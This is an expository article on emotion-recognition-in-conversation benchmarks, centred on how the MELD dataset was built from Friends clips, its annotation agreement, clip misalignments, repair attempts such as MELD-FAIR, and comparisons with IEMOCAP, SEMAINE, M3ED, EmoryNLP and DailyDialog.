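# MELD and other emotion-recognition datasets for conversational video as tests of affective understanding in AI systems

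## The task and the terms it uses

Emotion recognition in conversation (ERC) is the task of naming the emotion of each utterance in a dialogue, given the dialogue around it. An utterance is one stretch of speech by one speaker, often a single sentence. ERC became a distinct research field in the late 2010s, and two datasets have served as its standard tests: IEMOCAP, in which pairs of actors perform scripted and improvised scenes, and MELD, a set of about 13,700 short clips from the American sitcom *Friends*. Each MELD clip has one of seven labels (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral), and a system gets the clip right if it gives that label.

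Developers test this ability because assistants and companion apps respond to the emotions they infer in users. *Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2019), an early survey of the field, gives the example of a medical chatbot that should convey urgency if the user has been injured and relief if not. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists content moderation, deception detection and therapeutic chatbots as uses where misreading an emotion does social harm as well as making the product worse.

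### Input and output

A dialogue is a sequence of utterances $u_1, \dots, u_N$, each with a speaker $p_i$. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) defines the multimodal version of the task, in which each utterance comes in three modalities, or channels of information: the words $u_i^t$, the voice $u_i^a$ and the picture $u_i^v$. The system must give every utterance one label $e_i$ from a fixed set $\mathcal{Y}$, which has seven members for MELD.

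Under this definition, the system receives a transcript, the identity of each speaker, and utterances that are already segmented. A live assistant has to work these out for itself. *Deep Emotion Recognition in Textual Conversations* (Pereira, Moniz and Carvalho, 2024) points out that real-time recognition means finding where an expression of emotion starts and stops while also naming it. The definition also allows the system to read ahead, because all $N$ utterances are input and the label for the third can draw on the tenth. Some researchers rule this out. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues, 2026), for example, supplies only the turns that come before the target.

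Many utterances mean little without the surrounding dialogue. If a friend asks, "So you got the job?" and the reply is "Yeah," the emotion is probably joy. If the question was "So they gave the job to him?", the same "Yeah" is more likely sadness or anger. The words alone don't show which, but a flat or clipped voice might. Such short replies are common in sitcom dialogue. *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika et al., 2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that about 42% of the dataset's utterances are shorter than five words.

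Sometimes even the full dialogue is not enough to identify a speaker's emotion. The 2019 survey by Poria and colleagues gives the example "Lehman Brothers' stock is plummeting!!", which is good or bad news depending on whether the speaker would profit from the crash.

### Labels, votes and kappa

MELD's labels are categorical, meaning that each utterance gets one word from a fixed list of seven. Six of the words name the emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman proposed as basic, and the seventh is "neutral". Dimensional labels instead place an utterance on continuous scales, usually valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (controlled to in control). Anger, for example, is high in arousal, and fear is low in dominance. Dimensional labels make it easy to compute how far apart two emotional states are, but categorical labels are easier for people to assign.

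Several people, called annotators, usually label each utterance independently. The label that most of them chose becomes the gold label, which the dataset counts as correct. If two annotators choose anger and one chooses sadness, the gold label is anger, and a system that answers sadness is wrong even though one annotator gave the same answer. This approach rests on the assumption that each utterance has one unambiguous correct emotion, which Ben Khalifa and colleagues call central to the field and rarely questioned. MELD's creators discarded utterances for which all three annotators chose different labels. For the line "Or, call an ambulance," for example, the annotators chose anger, surprise and neutral.

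One way to check how reliable gold labels are is to measure how often the annotators agreed, but raw agreement overstates reliability when one label dominates. About 48% of MELD's test utterances are labelled neutral. Two people who labelled the test utterances at random, using each label as often as it appears in the gold labels, would still agree on about 29% of them.

Kappa corrects for this. It is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators actually reached:

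$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement. Cohen's kappa, the version for two annotators, bases $p_e$ on how often each annotator used each label, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* describes.

Suppose two annotators sort 100 utterances into joy and neutral. Both choose neutral for 50 and both choose joy for 20, so they agree on 70%. Annotator A chose neutral 60 times and annotator B 70 times. By chance they would both choose neutral with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and both choose joy with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which makes $p_e$ = 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means that 70% agreement is only about a third of the way from the level expected by chance to perfect agreement.

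Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. The formula is the same, but $p_o$ is now the share of annotator pairs who agree on an utterance, averaged over all utterances, and $p_e$ comes from how often the whole group used each label. For example, three annotators might label four utterances. All three choose neutral for the first and joy for the second. They split two to one for neutral on the third and two to one for joy on the fourth. The pairwise agreement is 1, 1, 1/3 and 1/3, which averages 0.67. The group used the two labels equally often, so $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.33. A majority vote still gives all four utterances a gold label, so someone who downloads only the gold labels cannot tell the unanimous ones from the split ones.

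Kappa has no fixed threshold for acceptable agreement. Researchers often call values of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but those cut-offs are based on opinion. Kappa also depends on how many labels there are and how evenly the annotators use them.

### Whose emotion

Kappa measures whether annotators agree with one another, not whether they are right about the speaker. Whether they are right depends on what "the emotion of an utterance" refers to. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. The emotion a person feels is a private state caused by an event. The emotion they express is their attempt to share that state, in words or by other means. The emotion others perceive is how an audience interprets that attempt. The three can differ in ordinary life. For example, someone disappointed by a present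 may act delighted and seem merely polite to the giver.

Almost all ERC datasets record perceived emotion, largely for convenience. In their survey, Poria and colleagues consider self-assessment by the speakers arguably the best basis for labels, but people cannot keep tagging their own feelings without disrupting the conversation. IEMOCAP is a partial exception to the survey's claim that nobody had yet asked speakers to label themselves afterwards. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) uses 2,411 of IEMOCAP's 10,039 segments, for which the actors rated their own emotions after watching their recordings.

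MELD could not have asked its speakers what they felt, because they are fictional characters. Chandler Bing, for example, has no private state to report. He has only the lines written for him, an actor's delivery, and three annotators' judgments of the clip.

With real people, researchers can measure how much perceived emotion differs from the other two, and the difference is considerable. Bagdon and colleagues collected 7,200 social media posts from the people who wrote them, along with the writers' own account of the emotion in each post, and had three readers label 1,440 of the posts. Readers matched each other with an average F1 of 0.57 (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and higher means a closer match), but they matched the writer with only 0.47. Taking the readers' majority vote raised that only to 0.48. Since a vote cancels out individual readers' mistakes, most of the mismatch probably comes from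 readers misjudging the writer in the same direction, or from information missing from the post.

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 729 posts by 123 American users, with 27 emotions plus neutral. Kappa between the outsiders' majority vote and the author's own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race did better (average F1 of 0.32) than those who differed on at least two of these (0.28). Language models did better than both groups, at 0.40, but this is still a poor match. For customer-service chats, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports agreement of about 0.21 between customers' own labels and those of outside annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

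Models trained on observers' labels inherit the observers' limits, and El-Tawil and colleagues show how severe these can be. They trained a model on podcast speakers' voices, using observers' ratings, and tested it on recorded monologues whose speakers had rated their own state straight afterwards. For arousal, the model's output correlated at 0.48 with observers' ratings and at 0.03 with the speakers' own, where 1 is a perfect match. It was a fair guide to how excited people sounded but essentially no guide to how excited they felt. For valence, the correlation with speakers' own ratings was higher, at around 0.3 for most of the models they tried. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 when speakers were discussing something of great personal significance, as judged by a language model.

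On IEMOCAP, the actors' ratings of themselves are much closer to the observers' ratings, at 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. This is probably because the actors were watching themselves on video, which put them in roughly the same position as the observers.

A model can show the same pattern without having learned from such labels. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a model that takes in images and text described the emotions of people working with a robot. Its descriptions had a similarity of 0.86 to those of human observers and, in a second study, 0.69 to the participants' own reports. The participants gave these reports only after the task, so faulty memory may explain part of the difference.

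None of these studies used a sitcom. Comic actors try to make their characters' feelings clear, so the gap between expressed and perceived emotion is probably smaller in *Friends* than in a Facebook post. A MELD score therefore gives little information about how well a system recognizes emotion in people who hide what they feel or show it badly.

### Trained and zero-shot systems

Researchers test two kinds of system on these datasets. One kind, the trained (or fine-tuned) classifier, learns from the dataset itself. MELD has 9,989 utterances for training, 1,109 for development and 2,610 for testing. Developers adjust the classifier until its outputs on the training utterances match the gold labels, then score it on the test utterances. Both sets come from the same show and the same labelling effort, so besides whatever it learns about emotion, the classifier can pick up the annotators' habits,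 such as how annoyed a character has to sound before they stop choosing neutral. Ben Khalifa and colleagues warn that fine-tuned models may exploit cues peculiar to one dataset and then perform poorly on others.

In zero-shot testing, the model gets no training on the dataset. The tester gives it the dialogue and a list of permitted labels, with an instruction to name the emotion of one utterance. Some of the models tested accept only text, while others, called omni models, are general-purpose models that accept text, audio and video together.

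*OmniVox* (2025) includes sample model answers for MELD's audio. GPT-4o-Audio labelled the line "Hey, Joey, could you pass the cheese?" neutral, with the explanation that the voice showed no sign of heightened emotion. In a harder clip, Chandler confronts his mother with the line "You kissed my best Ross!" Gemini 2.0 labelled it anger, citing an accusatory tone and a stress on "kissed". The label is plausible, but the explanation wrongly described a woman upset with a man for kissing her best friend. An ERC score would not reflect this error because it depends only on the label.

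A classifier trained on MELD has had thousands of examples of how its annotators assigned emotion labels, while a zero-shot model has had none. If the zero-shot model scores lower, this may be partly because it recognizes emotion less well and partly because it lacks information about the annotators' labeling conventions. The score alone does not separate these two causes.

"Zero-shot" also describes a model's relation to one dataset, and the model may well have been trained on similar tasks elsewhere. *CLUE* (Wu, Wu and Goldwasser, 2026) trained a small language model on 2,568 examples from Mandarin instant-messaging conversations, some of them labelled for emotion, and then tested it on MELD, where its score rose by about three points. That is still a zero-shot result for MELD. The term also does not guarantee that the material is new to the model. Transcripts of *Friends* have circulated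 online for decades and MELD's labels have been public since 2018, so a general-purpose model's training data may include both.

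## How MELD was made from episodes of Friends

MELD began as a text dataset called EmotionLines, which researchers at Academia Sinica in Taiwan and Carnegie Mellon University released in 2018. MELD's creators took the *Friends* dialogues from EmotionLines, found each line in the episodes, and had new annotators relabel every line while watching the video.

### Transcripts and crowd workers

Chen, Hsu and colleagues (2018) built EmotionLines from scripts of the first nine seasons of *Friends*, treating each scene as one dialogue. They sorted the scenes by length into four groups (5 to 9 utterances, 10 to 14, 15 to 19, and 20 to 24) and drew 250 at random from each, for a total of 1,000 dialogues and 14,503 utterances. The sample therefore leaves out very short and very long scenes, and its mix of lengths comes from the researchers' sampling rather than from the show. EmotionLines also includes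 1,000 Facebook Messenger chats, which MELD does not use.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read each dialogue and gave every utterance one of the seven labels, taking the rest of the dialogue into account. They had to think for at least three seconds before each answer. Pay ranged from 10 cents for the shortest dialogues to 25 cents for the longest, or between one and two cents per utterance. According to *SocialNLP EmotionX 2019 Challenge Overview* (Shmueli and Ku, 2019), workers had to come from an English-speaking country and have completed at least 2,000 tasks, with an approval rate of 98% or more.

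None of the workers saw the actors while labelling. Chen and colleagues chose this because they worried that annotators who watch a video may judge by a face or tone of voice without taking in the words. Using the surrounding lines as context, the workers labelled Ross's "Okay!" in one scene as anger and Rachel's "Okay." straight after it as neutral.

An emotion became the gold label if at least three of the five workers chose it. The 2,772 utterances without such a majority, 19% of the total, went into an extra category misleadingly called "non-neutral"; "no majority" would have been a better name. MELD's creators, Poria and colleagues, describe these as lines that the workers agreed were not neutral, without agreeing on the emotion. The votes that Shmueli and Ku print don't fit that description. For Ross's line "No, I-I'm saying I liked her", which is in the category, two workers chose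 neutral and one each chose sadness, anger and surprise.

Fleiss' kappa for the *Friends* half was 0.34. In a slightly enlarged version of the data, Shmueli and Ku found that agreement was highest for joy (0.40) and lowest for fear and disgust (0.18 each). One worker wrote to them that the emotion in a line was often not among the seven options.

### From script to clip

A script does not show when a character speaks a line, so Poria and colleagues took the times from the episodes' subtitle files. They required that the times within a dialogue increase and that all its lines come from the same episode and scene.

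These checks exposed errors in EmotionLines. One dialogue starts with six lines from season 6, in which Joey talks to his agent Estelle, and ends with three lines from season 5, in which a man called Gary asks the friends if they are free that night. Poria and colleagues write that "a few" dialogues had this problem and that they filtered them out. They must also have split many dialogues, because the number rose from 1,000 in EmotionLines to 1,433 in MELD, even though MELD has 795 fewer utterances. The average dialogue shrank from 14.5 utterances to 9.6.

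Subtitle times are also too coarse for cutting clips, because several utterances often share the same start and end time. Poria and colleagues therefore used Gentle, a program that matches a transcript to a recording and estimates when each word occurs. They used these estimates to cut a video clip and an audio file for each utterance.

### Labelling again with the video

Three graduate students relabelled every utterance, this time with the clip available. Kappa rose to 0.43, still far from full agreement.

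The video may well explain the improvement, as Poria and colleagues claim, and the annotators told them that the clips had helped. But the annotators were also different. A large pool of crowd workers had labelled EmotionLines one dialogue at a time, while the same three students labelled all of MELD, which gave them more chance to develop shared habits. To isolate the effect of the video, someone would have to give comparable annotators only the transcripts.

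The paper's main example of a changed label is Chandler's line "This guy fell asleep!" The crowd workers reached no majority on it, but the students chose anger. When Poria and colleagues checked the clip, they found an angry, frustrated face and a high vocal tone. The label for Chandler's line "He fell asleep too!" changed in the same way. In both cases, the students used the video to label a line that was unclear from the transcript, not to replace a label that readers had agreed on. For most utterances, the MELD label matches the EmotionLines one.

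The totals fit this picture:

| Label | EmotionLines (*Friends*) | MELD, all | MELD, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6,530 | 6,436 | 1,256 |
| Joy | 1,710 | 2,308 | 402 |
| Surprise | 1,657 | 1,636 | 281 |
| Anger | 759 | 1,607 | 345 |
| Sadness | 498 | 1,002 | 208 |
| Disgust | 331 | 361 | 68 |
| Fear | 246 | 358 | 50 |
| No majority ("non-neutral") | 2,772 | – | – |
| Total | 14,503 | 13,708 | 2,610 |

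The number of lines labeled anger or sadness roughly doubled, joy grew by a third, and neutral hardly changed. Most of the unresolved lines were therefore probably labeled anger, joy or sadness.

Where all three students disagreed on a line, Poria and colleagues removed the whole dialogue to avoid leaving gaps in the conversation. They report losing 89 lines in 11 dialogues this way. The 89 is probably the total number of lines in those dialogues. If it counted only the lines on which all three students disagreed, there would be about eight per dialogue, in a dataset whose dialogues average fewer than ten lines. On either reading, unresolved lines fell from 19% of the data to less than 1%, partly because two matching votes out of three are easier to get than three out of five.

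### The finished dataset

MELD's 1,433 dialogues divide into 1,039 for training, 114 for development and 280 for testing. (Ben Khalifa and colleagues count 1,038 for training.) The average utterance has eight words and lasts 3.6 seconds, and the longest has 69 words. A typical dialogue has two or three speakers and three different emotions.

Some emotion labels in MELD are very rare. The test set has only 50 fear utterances, so each one changes the share that a system detects by two percentage points, and a few lucky or unlucky answers can noticeably change the result for that emotion.

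The test set also contains few new people. Joey, Ross, Rachel, Phoebe, Monica and Chandler speak 83% of all utterances, and nearly the same share of the test set. Most test utterances therefore come from people whose voices and faces appear in hundreds of training examples, so a classifier's score gives little indication of how well it would do with new speakers.

Poria and colleagues also count emotion shifts, where a speaker's label differs from the label of that speaker's previous utterance in the same dialogue. They report 4,003 in the training set, 427 in the development set and 1,003 in the test set, and call shifts very frequent. A rough calculation for the test set supports this. About 730 of its 2,610 utterances are a speaker's first in the dialogue (280 dialogues with an average of 2.6 speakers) and so cannot be shifts. Of the remaining 1,880 or so, about 53% are shifts, compared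 with about 71% if labels followed one another at random. A speaker's previous emotion therefore helps somewhat in guessing the next one, but a system that always repeated it would be wrong more than half the time.

For example, MELD includes an excerpt from a season 8 episode in which Chandler is at a job interview. The interviewer tells him that he will be heading a whole division and have a lot of duties, and Chandler answers, "I see." The interviewer adds that there will be perhaps 30 people under him, so he can pass some of the work on to them. Chandler says, "Good to know," and the interviewer offers to go into detail. These five utterances are all labeled neutral. Chandler's reply to the offer, "No, don't. I beg of you!", is labeled fear.

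Fear is probably the closest of the seven options to Chandler's dread of hearing more. But the line is also a joke, and a system could choose the right label without detecting the humor. Chandler's move from neutral to fear counts as one shift.

### Sentiment labels and the kappa of 0.91

Each MELD utterance has an emotion label and a sentiment label, which is positive, negative or neutral. For six of the seven emotions, Poria and colleagues derived the sentiment from the emotion by a fixed rule. Anger, disgust, fear and sadness count as negative, joy as positive, and neutral as neutral.

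The three annotators judged each surprise utterance as positive or negative, because surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant. In the conversation between Joey and Estelle, Estelle's surprise that Joey has come back to her is labeled positive, and Joey's surprise at the suggestion that he ever left is labeled negative.

Annotators had to decide the sentiment only of utterances labeled as surprise, which make up 12% of MELD. For the other 88%, sentiment follows automatically from the gold emotion label. The paper gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 for sentiment and 0.43 for emotion, but this difference does not show that people who disagree about the exact emotion nearly always agree on whether it is good or bad.

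What 0.91 does mean depends on which utterances went into the calculation. If it covers only the surprise utterances, the annotators agreed very well on which surprises were pleasant. If it covers the whole dataset, with the rule-based labels counted as agreement, the result is much worse than it looks. Suppose that positive and negative surprises are about equally common. Chance agreement across the three sentiment labels is then about 0.36, and a kappa of 0.91 corresponds to an observed agreement of

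$$p_o = 0.36 + 0.91 \times (1 - 0.36) \approx 0.94.$$

The remaining disagreement, about 6% of all utterances, would have to come entirely from the 12% labelled surprise. Pairs of annotators would have disagreed on nearly half of those, about as often as if they had chosen between two labels at random.

The figure could describe agreement on sentiment in general only if Poria and colleagues had converted each annotator's emotion vote into a sentiment and compared the results. That is hard to reconcile with the emotion kappa of 0.43, because almost all disagreements would have to be between emotions of the same sentiment, such as anger and sadness, and almost none about whether a line was neutral.

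### Misplaced clips and unmarked speakers

Researchers who tried to use MELD's audio and video found that many clips don't match their transcripts. Carneiro, Weber and Wermter (2022), in *Whose Emotion Matters?*, suspect that the automatic cutting with Gentle caused the mismatches. In one of their examples, a character asks "Really?!" and another answers "Absolutely. You can relax." The clip for "Really?!" also contains the other speaker's "Absolutely". The clip for the answer starts too late, at "You can relax", and runs into the next sentence.

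The job interview has the same kind of fault. According to MELD's time stamps, Chandler's "I see" and the interviewer's next line start at the same moment. The two clips share about three seconds of sound, more than half of the interviewer's clip. A system that uses the audio may therefore process one character's voice and lose points for not identifying another character's emotion. If the annotators worked from the same clips, the fault may have affected some of their labels too.

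MELD's clips often show several people, and the dataset does not mark which one is speaking. For this reason, Poria and colleagues left visual data out of their first experiments. In November 2023, a user asked on MELD's issue list how to tell which face is the speaker's. Identifying the speaker automatically is difficult in sitcom footage because the speaker may be small, partly hidden or in the background, other characters move their mouths, and there is a laugh track.

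MELD's speaker names also don't always identify one person. Wang and Beigi (2025), in *Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, found that a name such as "Waiter" can cover different actors in different episodes. Other entries name a group, such as "All", "Guys" or "Phoebe and Rachel". Systems that build a profile of each speaker across dialogues would merge several people into one. The effect on overall scores is probably small, because the six main characters speak most of the lines. *MELT* (2025), a version of MELD that the language model GPT-4o relabelled, leaves out characters such as "Receptionist" and "1st Customer" because their names told the model too little.

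Carneiro and colleagues also list individual faults. One video file is corrupted and another is missing. Two test clips run for more than 45 seconds, far longer than their lines take to say. Ten transcripts include a description in brackets or parentheses alongside the spoken words, and two contain only a description. One dialogue is out of order. Apart from these entries, the transcripts are reliable, so the defects mainly affect systems that use audio or video. At the time of their paper, most systems tested on MELD used only the text.

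### Two attempts at repair

Carneiro and colleagues recut the clips and released the result as MELD-FAIR. They worked through one dialogue at a time:

1. They joined the audio of all its clips in order, trimmed the overlaps, and inserted up to a quarter of a second of silence wherever the time stamps left a gap.
2. They joined the transcripts in the same order.
3. A speech-recognition model, Wav2Vec2, estimated how probable each letter was at each moment of the audio.
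4. An algorithm found the most probable position for the whole transcript, and the researchers cut new clips at the points where each utterance began and ended.

The method treats the dialogue as a whole, so it can recover words that ended up in a neighbouring clip. In the example above, it moves "Absolutely" out of the clip for "Really?!" and back to the start of the clip where it belongs.

To find the speaker, they detected all the faces in every frame and tracked each one across frames. A model called TalkNet-ASD then scored how well each face's movements matched the sound, and they kept the faces it identified as speaking.

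This produced a clip and a speaker's face for 13,286 of the 13,708 utterances, or 96.9%. The missing utterances are scattered across dialogues, which is awkward for systems that use earlier lines as context. In the test set, 49 of the 280 dialogues are missing at least one utterance.

No one had marked the correct start and end times by hand, so Carneiro and colleagues checked the new cuts indirectly. They trained a model to recognize the six main characters by voice, reasoning that a well-cut clip should contain mostly the voice of the character named in the transcript. The model identified the right character 67% of the time when trained and tested on the original clips, and 78% of the time with the new ones. This is good evidence that the cuts improved, but it does not show how many are still wrong, because some of the remaining errors surely come from the voice model.

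Wang and Beigi first gave separate identities to speakers who shared a name, which resulted in 352 individuals, and dropped the group entries. They then inspected sample frames and removed 182 utterances in which the speaker never appeared, as in some phone calls, or the video did not match the words.

For the audio, they transcribed every clip again with the speech recognizer Whisper and compared the result with MELD's text. They removed 91 clips in which Whisper found no words. The rest had to pass two tests, one for similar meaning and one for similar spelling and length. In one clip, MELD's transcript is "Yeah!", but Whisper transcribed it as "Yeah, it really has been great, too." The clip narrowly passed the first test but failed the second because the lengths differed too much. Finally, they compared the faces in each clip with a reference for the named speaker and dropped the clip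 if none matched.

Only 10,244 of the 13,708 utterances (75%) remained, and the test set shrank from 2,610 to 1,966. Wang and Beigi attribute most of the losses to mismatched audio and text. Some of the removed clips may be sound. A clip can fail because the speaker has turned away from the camera, which is a problem for a face-reading system but not an error in the dataset. Whisper also makes mistakes, and one wrongly transcribed word can be enough to make a one-word line fail.

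MELD-FAIR kept far more of the data because it adjusted the start and end points of misaligned clips, which Wang and Beigi discarded. Wang and Beigi's filter may have changed the difficulty of the test. They report that misalignment is most common in clips of one or two seconds, so the filter probably removed many ambiguous short replies. They did not analyse which emotions or speakers the discarded clips contained. Scores on their 1,966 test utterances are therefore not directly comparable with scores on the original 2,610.

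Neither project revised the emotion labels. A system tested on either version gets cleaner input, but its answers are still scored against the majority vote of the same three annotators.

### The annotators' votes

MELD's label files have eleven columns, which give each utterance's words, speaker, emotion and sentiment, its start and end times, its season and episode, and several identification numbers. The archive on MELD's project page, *A dataset for Emotion Recognition in Multiparty Conversations*, also contains the video clips. The public files do not include the annotators' individual votes.

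The votes for EmotionLines are public. Each utterance has a seven-digit code that gives the number of votes for each label in a fixed order, so 2000030 means two votes for neutral and three for surprise. Inoshita and Ueno (2026) used these votes in *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* to calculate that the five workers were not unanimous on 72.6% of utterances. That figure appears to include the Messenger chats, where majorities were more common, so disagreement on the *Friends* lines was probably higher.

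Researchers could look up the EmotionLines votes for lines that also appear in MELD, but those votes came from people who had only read the script. For "This guy fell asleep!", they would show how five readers voted, but not whether all three students who watched Chandler say it labeled it anger or only two did.

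## What other conversational datasets label

MELD's annotators watched a sitcom clip and chose one of seven labels. Other conversational datasets differ in who speaks, what annotators see, which answers they can give and which utterances count in the test.

### Who is speaking

*IEMOCAP* (Busso, Bulut and colleagues, 2008) is the oldest of the widely used datasets. It has about twelve hours of recordings of ten actors (seven professionals and three drama students). Each pair, one man and one woman, performed three short plays from memory and improvised eight scenarios. In one scenario, an airline employee tries to calm a passenger who has been offered $50 for a bag the airline lost. The recordings contain 10,039 speaker turns, slightly more than half of them from the plays.

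Researchers often train on four pairs of actors and test on the fifth, as *DialogueRNN* (2018) does, so the test actors are new to the system. But every pair performed the same three plays, so a text classifier may have seen many of the scripted test lines in training, with labels. MELD has the opposite weakness, since its test lines are mostly new but the voices and faces are familiar from training.

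SEMAINE is closer to ordinary talk. McKeown, Valstar and colleagues (2010), in *The SEMAINE Corpus of Emotionally Coloured Character Interactions*, recorded 20 people talking with a human operator, who played four characters in turn: sensible Prudence, cheerful Poppy, angry Spike and gloomy Obadiah. Each character tried to draw the user into its own mood. Neither side had a script, although users were not supposed to ask the characters questions.

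Other datasets label people talking to each other rather than to a character. RECOLA contains recordings of 46 French speakers solving a task together online, according to Human-IST, which hosts the dataset. The speakers reported their own feelings at several points, and six assistants rated the first five minutes of each recording. *Switchboard-Affect* (2025) adds labels of perceived emotion to Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. The paper also mentions an earlier study of Fisher, another collection of conversational speech, in which more than half of the randomly chosen sentences showed some emotion.

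Two of the standard datasets contain only text. *Emotion Detection on TV Show Transcripts with Sequence-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zahiri and Choi, 2017) introduced EmoryNLP, which has 12,606 utterances from the first four seasons of *Friends*. *DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017) has 13,118 short two-person dialogues collected from websites for practising English. These dialogues were written as examples of how people might talk in a shop or about a holiday, and may never have been spoken.

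M3ED is the non-English video dataset most similar to MELD. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gathered 990 two-person scenes from 56 Mandarin television series. They told the people choosing the scenes to look for emotional dialogue with clear faces and intelligible voices, which avoids much of MELD's trouble with crowded shots. The test scenes come from series that do not appear in the training data. The genre also affects how often each emotion appears. Anger makes up 21% of M3ED and happiness 9%, while MELD has more joy (17%) than anger (12%).

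CMU-MOSEI contains 23,453 utterances from YouTube videos in which one person speaks to the camera, usually to give an opinion. It often appears in lists of conversational datasets, and Wu and colleagues name it with IEMOCAP and MELD as a benchmark for emotion recognition in conversation. Zhao and colleagues rightly classify it as non-conversational. The speaker is not answering anyone, and the only earlier speech is their own. A system can therefore do well on CMU-MOSEI without being able to follow how one person's words affect another's feelings.

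### Which emotions annotators can choose

Busso and colleagues designed IEMOCAP's scenes to bring out happiness, anger, sadness, frustration and a neutral state. They included frustration because it matters in applications such as customer service. These five labels did not describe all the recordings well, so annotators could also choose excitement, surprise, fear, disgust or "other". The annotators watched the turns in order, with video and sound.

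This list separates some emotions that MELD's annotators had to combine. Chandler's "This guy fell asleep!" is labelled anger in MELD, although the MELD paper describes his face as both angry and frustrated. An IEMOCAP annotator could have chosen either word, or both. But these distinctions are hard to draw. On IEMOCAP turns with the gold label anger, 17% of the individual votes were for frustration, and on turns labelled happiness, 18% were for excitement.

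For the first quarter of EmoryNLP, Zahiri and Choi had crowd workers choose from 37 labels, and kappa was 0.008, almost exactly chance level. They then switched to seven labels: neutral and the six primary emotions of Gloria Willcox's 1982 "feeling wheel" (sad, mad, scared, joyful, peaceful and powerful). Kappa rose only to about 0.14. Peaceful and powerful were especially difficult, with all four workers agreeing on only about 1% of the utterances in each category. Zahiri and Choi explain that people often confuse them with neutral.

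M3ED has the same seven labels as MELD, but its annotators could choose several for one utterance and rank them. An emotion counts if at least two of the three annotators chose it. By this rule, 11% of utterances have more than one emotion, most often anger with disgust. IEMOCAP's annotators could also choose more than one emotion, but its usual gold label is a single emotion.

### Ratings and traces

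IEMOCAP also has dimensional labels. Two evaluators rated turns from 1 to 5 for valence, activation (another name for arousal) and dominance. For each scale they picked one of five cartoon figures, so their ratings did not depend on how they understood an emotion word.

One improvised scene shows how the two kinds of label differ. A woman is about to tell a friend that she is getting married, and keeps saying "guess what?" until he answers, "What?" The three annotators labelled his reply happiness, surprise and excitement, so it has no majority label. The valence and activation ratings are more informative. Both evaluators gave the reply 4 for valence, agreeing that he sounded pleased. For activation, one gave 4 and the other 2, which average to 3, a level neither chose.

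Researchers still use the ratings, for example to evaluate language models in *Beyond Text* (2026). Some convert them back into categories. *Attention-Augmented End-to-End Multi-Task Learning for Emotion Prediction from Speech* (2019) treats values up to 2 as low, values from 4 as high and everything between as middle. A system tested this way has to distinguish 3.5 from 4 but not 2.5 from 3.5.

SEMAINE's raters recorded continuous traces, from −1 to +1, for valence, activation, power, expectation and overall intensity. The data have a value every 0.2 seconds, or about 18 for an utterance of MELD's average length. *DialogueRNN* averages these values to get one answer per utterance, which hides any change within it. A sentence that starts pleased and ends disappointed can get the same average as one that stays neutral. Raters also tend to react a few seconds late, so some of the values may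 describe what came just before the utterance.

SEMAINE's raters also chose at least four of 27 optional descriptions for each recording. When McKeown and colleagues published their paper, the raters had used amusement 82 times and agreement or disagreement 79 times, but anger only 10 times and disgust twice. MELD has no label for amusement, so its annotators would have to choose joy or neutral instead.

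### What neutral covers

Neutral makes up 47% of MELD, 41% of M3ED and 30% of EmoryNLP. MELD and EmoryNLP come from the same show, so the difference between them is probably largely due to their different sets of labels. Some lines that MELD's annotators would call neutral may be labeled peaceful or powerful in EmoryNLP. The datasets also cover different seasons and had different annotators, which may account for some of the difference.

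In IEMOCAP, about 23% of the turns with a majority label are neutral. The share is higher in the improvised scenes (about 28%) than in the plays (about 17%), partly because several scenarios gave one actor a neutral role, such as an airline employee.

For DailyDialog, Li, Su and colleagues had three experts label each line with one of Ekman's six emotions or "other", which they introduced as a category for other emotions. Later papers treat "other" as the absence of emotion, and the dataset is often described as 83% neutral. *Emotion Recognition in Conversation using Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2022), for example, calls the category "No Emotion". But under the original definition, a grateful or proud line belongs in "other" along with a request for directions.

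Happiness accounts for another 12.5% of DailyDialog, which leaves about 4% for the remaining five emotions. The paper lists 74 fear utterances, but this must be a misprint for 174, the only one of the two numbers that fits its percentages and total. Pereira and colleagues seem to have used the misprint in their survey, where they report 1,156 "other" utterances for every fear utterance instead of about 490. Their survey's sample line from the dataset, "I was scared stiff of giving my first performance", is labeled disgust. With so few examples of each rare emotion, even occasional labeling errors like this can distort a score.

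### What is left out of the test

IEMOCAP loses the most data before testing. According to *Modulated Fusion using Transformer for Linguistic-Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2020), 7,532 of its 10,039 turns have a majority label. Researchers then drop the rare labels. One common version keeps six labels (happy, sad, neutral, angry, excited and frustrated) and 7,433 turns. Another keeps four labels by dropping frustration, which accounts for about a quarter of the majority labels, and merging excitement into happiness. This leaves 5,531 turns, or 55% of the original total.

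Annotators most often confused frustration with anger or neutral, and excitement with happiness. The four-label version is easier because it removes all of those distinctions, so its scores are not comparable with six-label scores.

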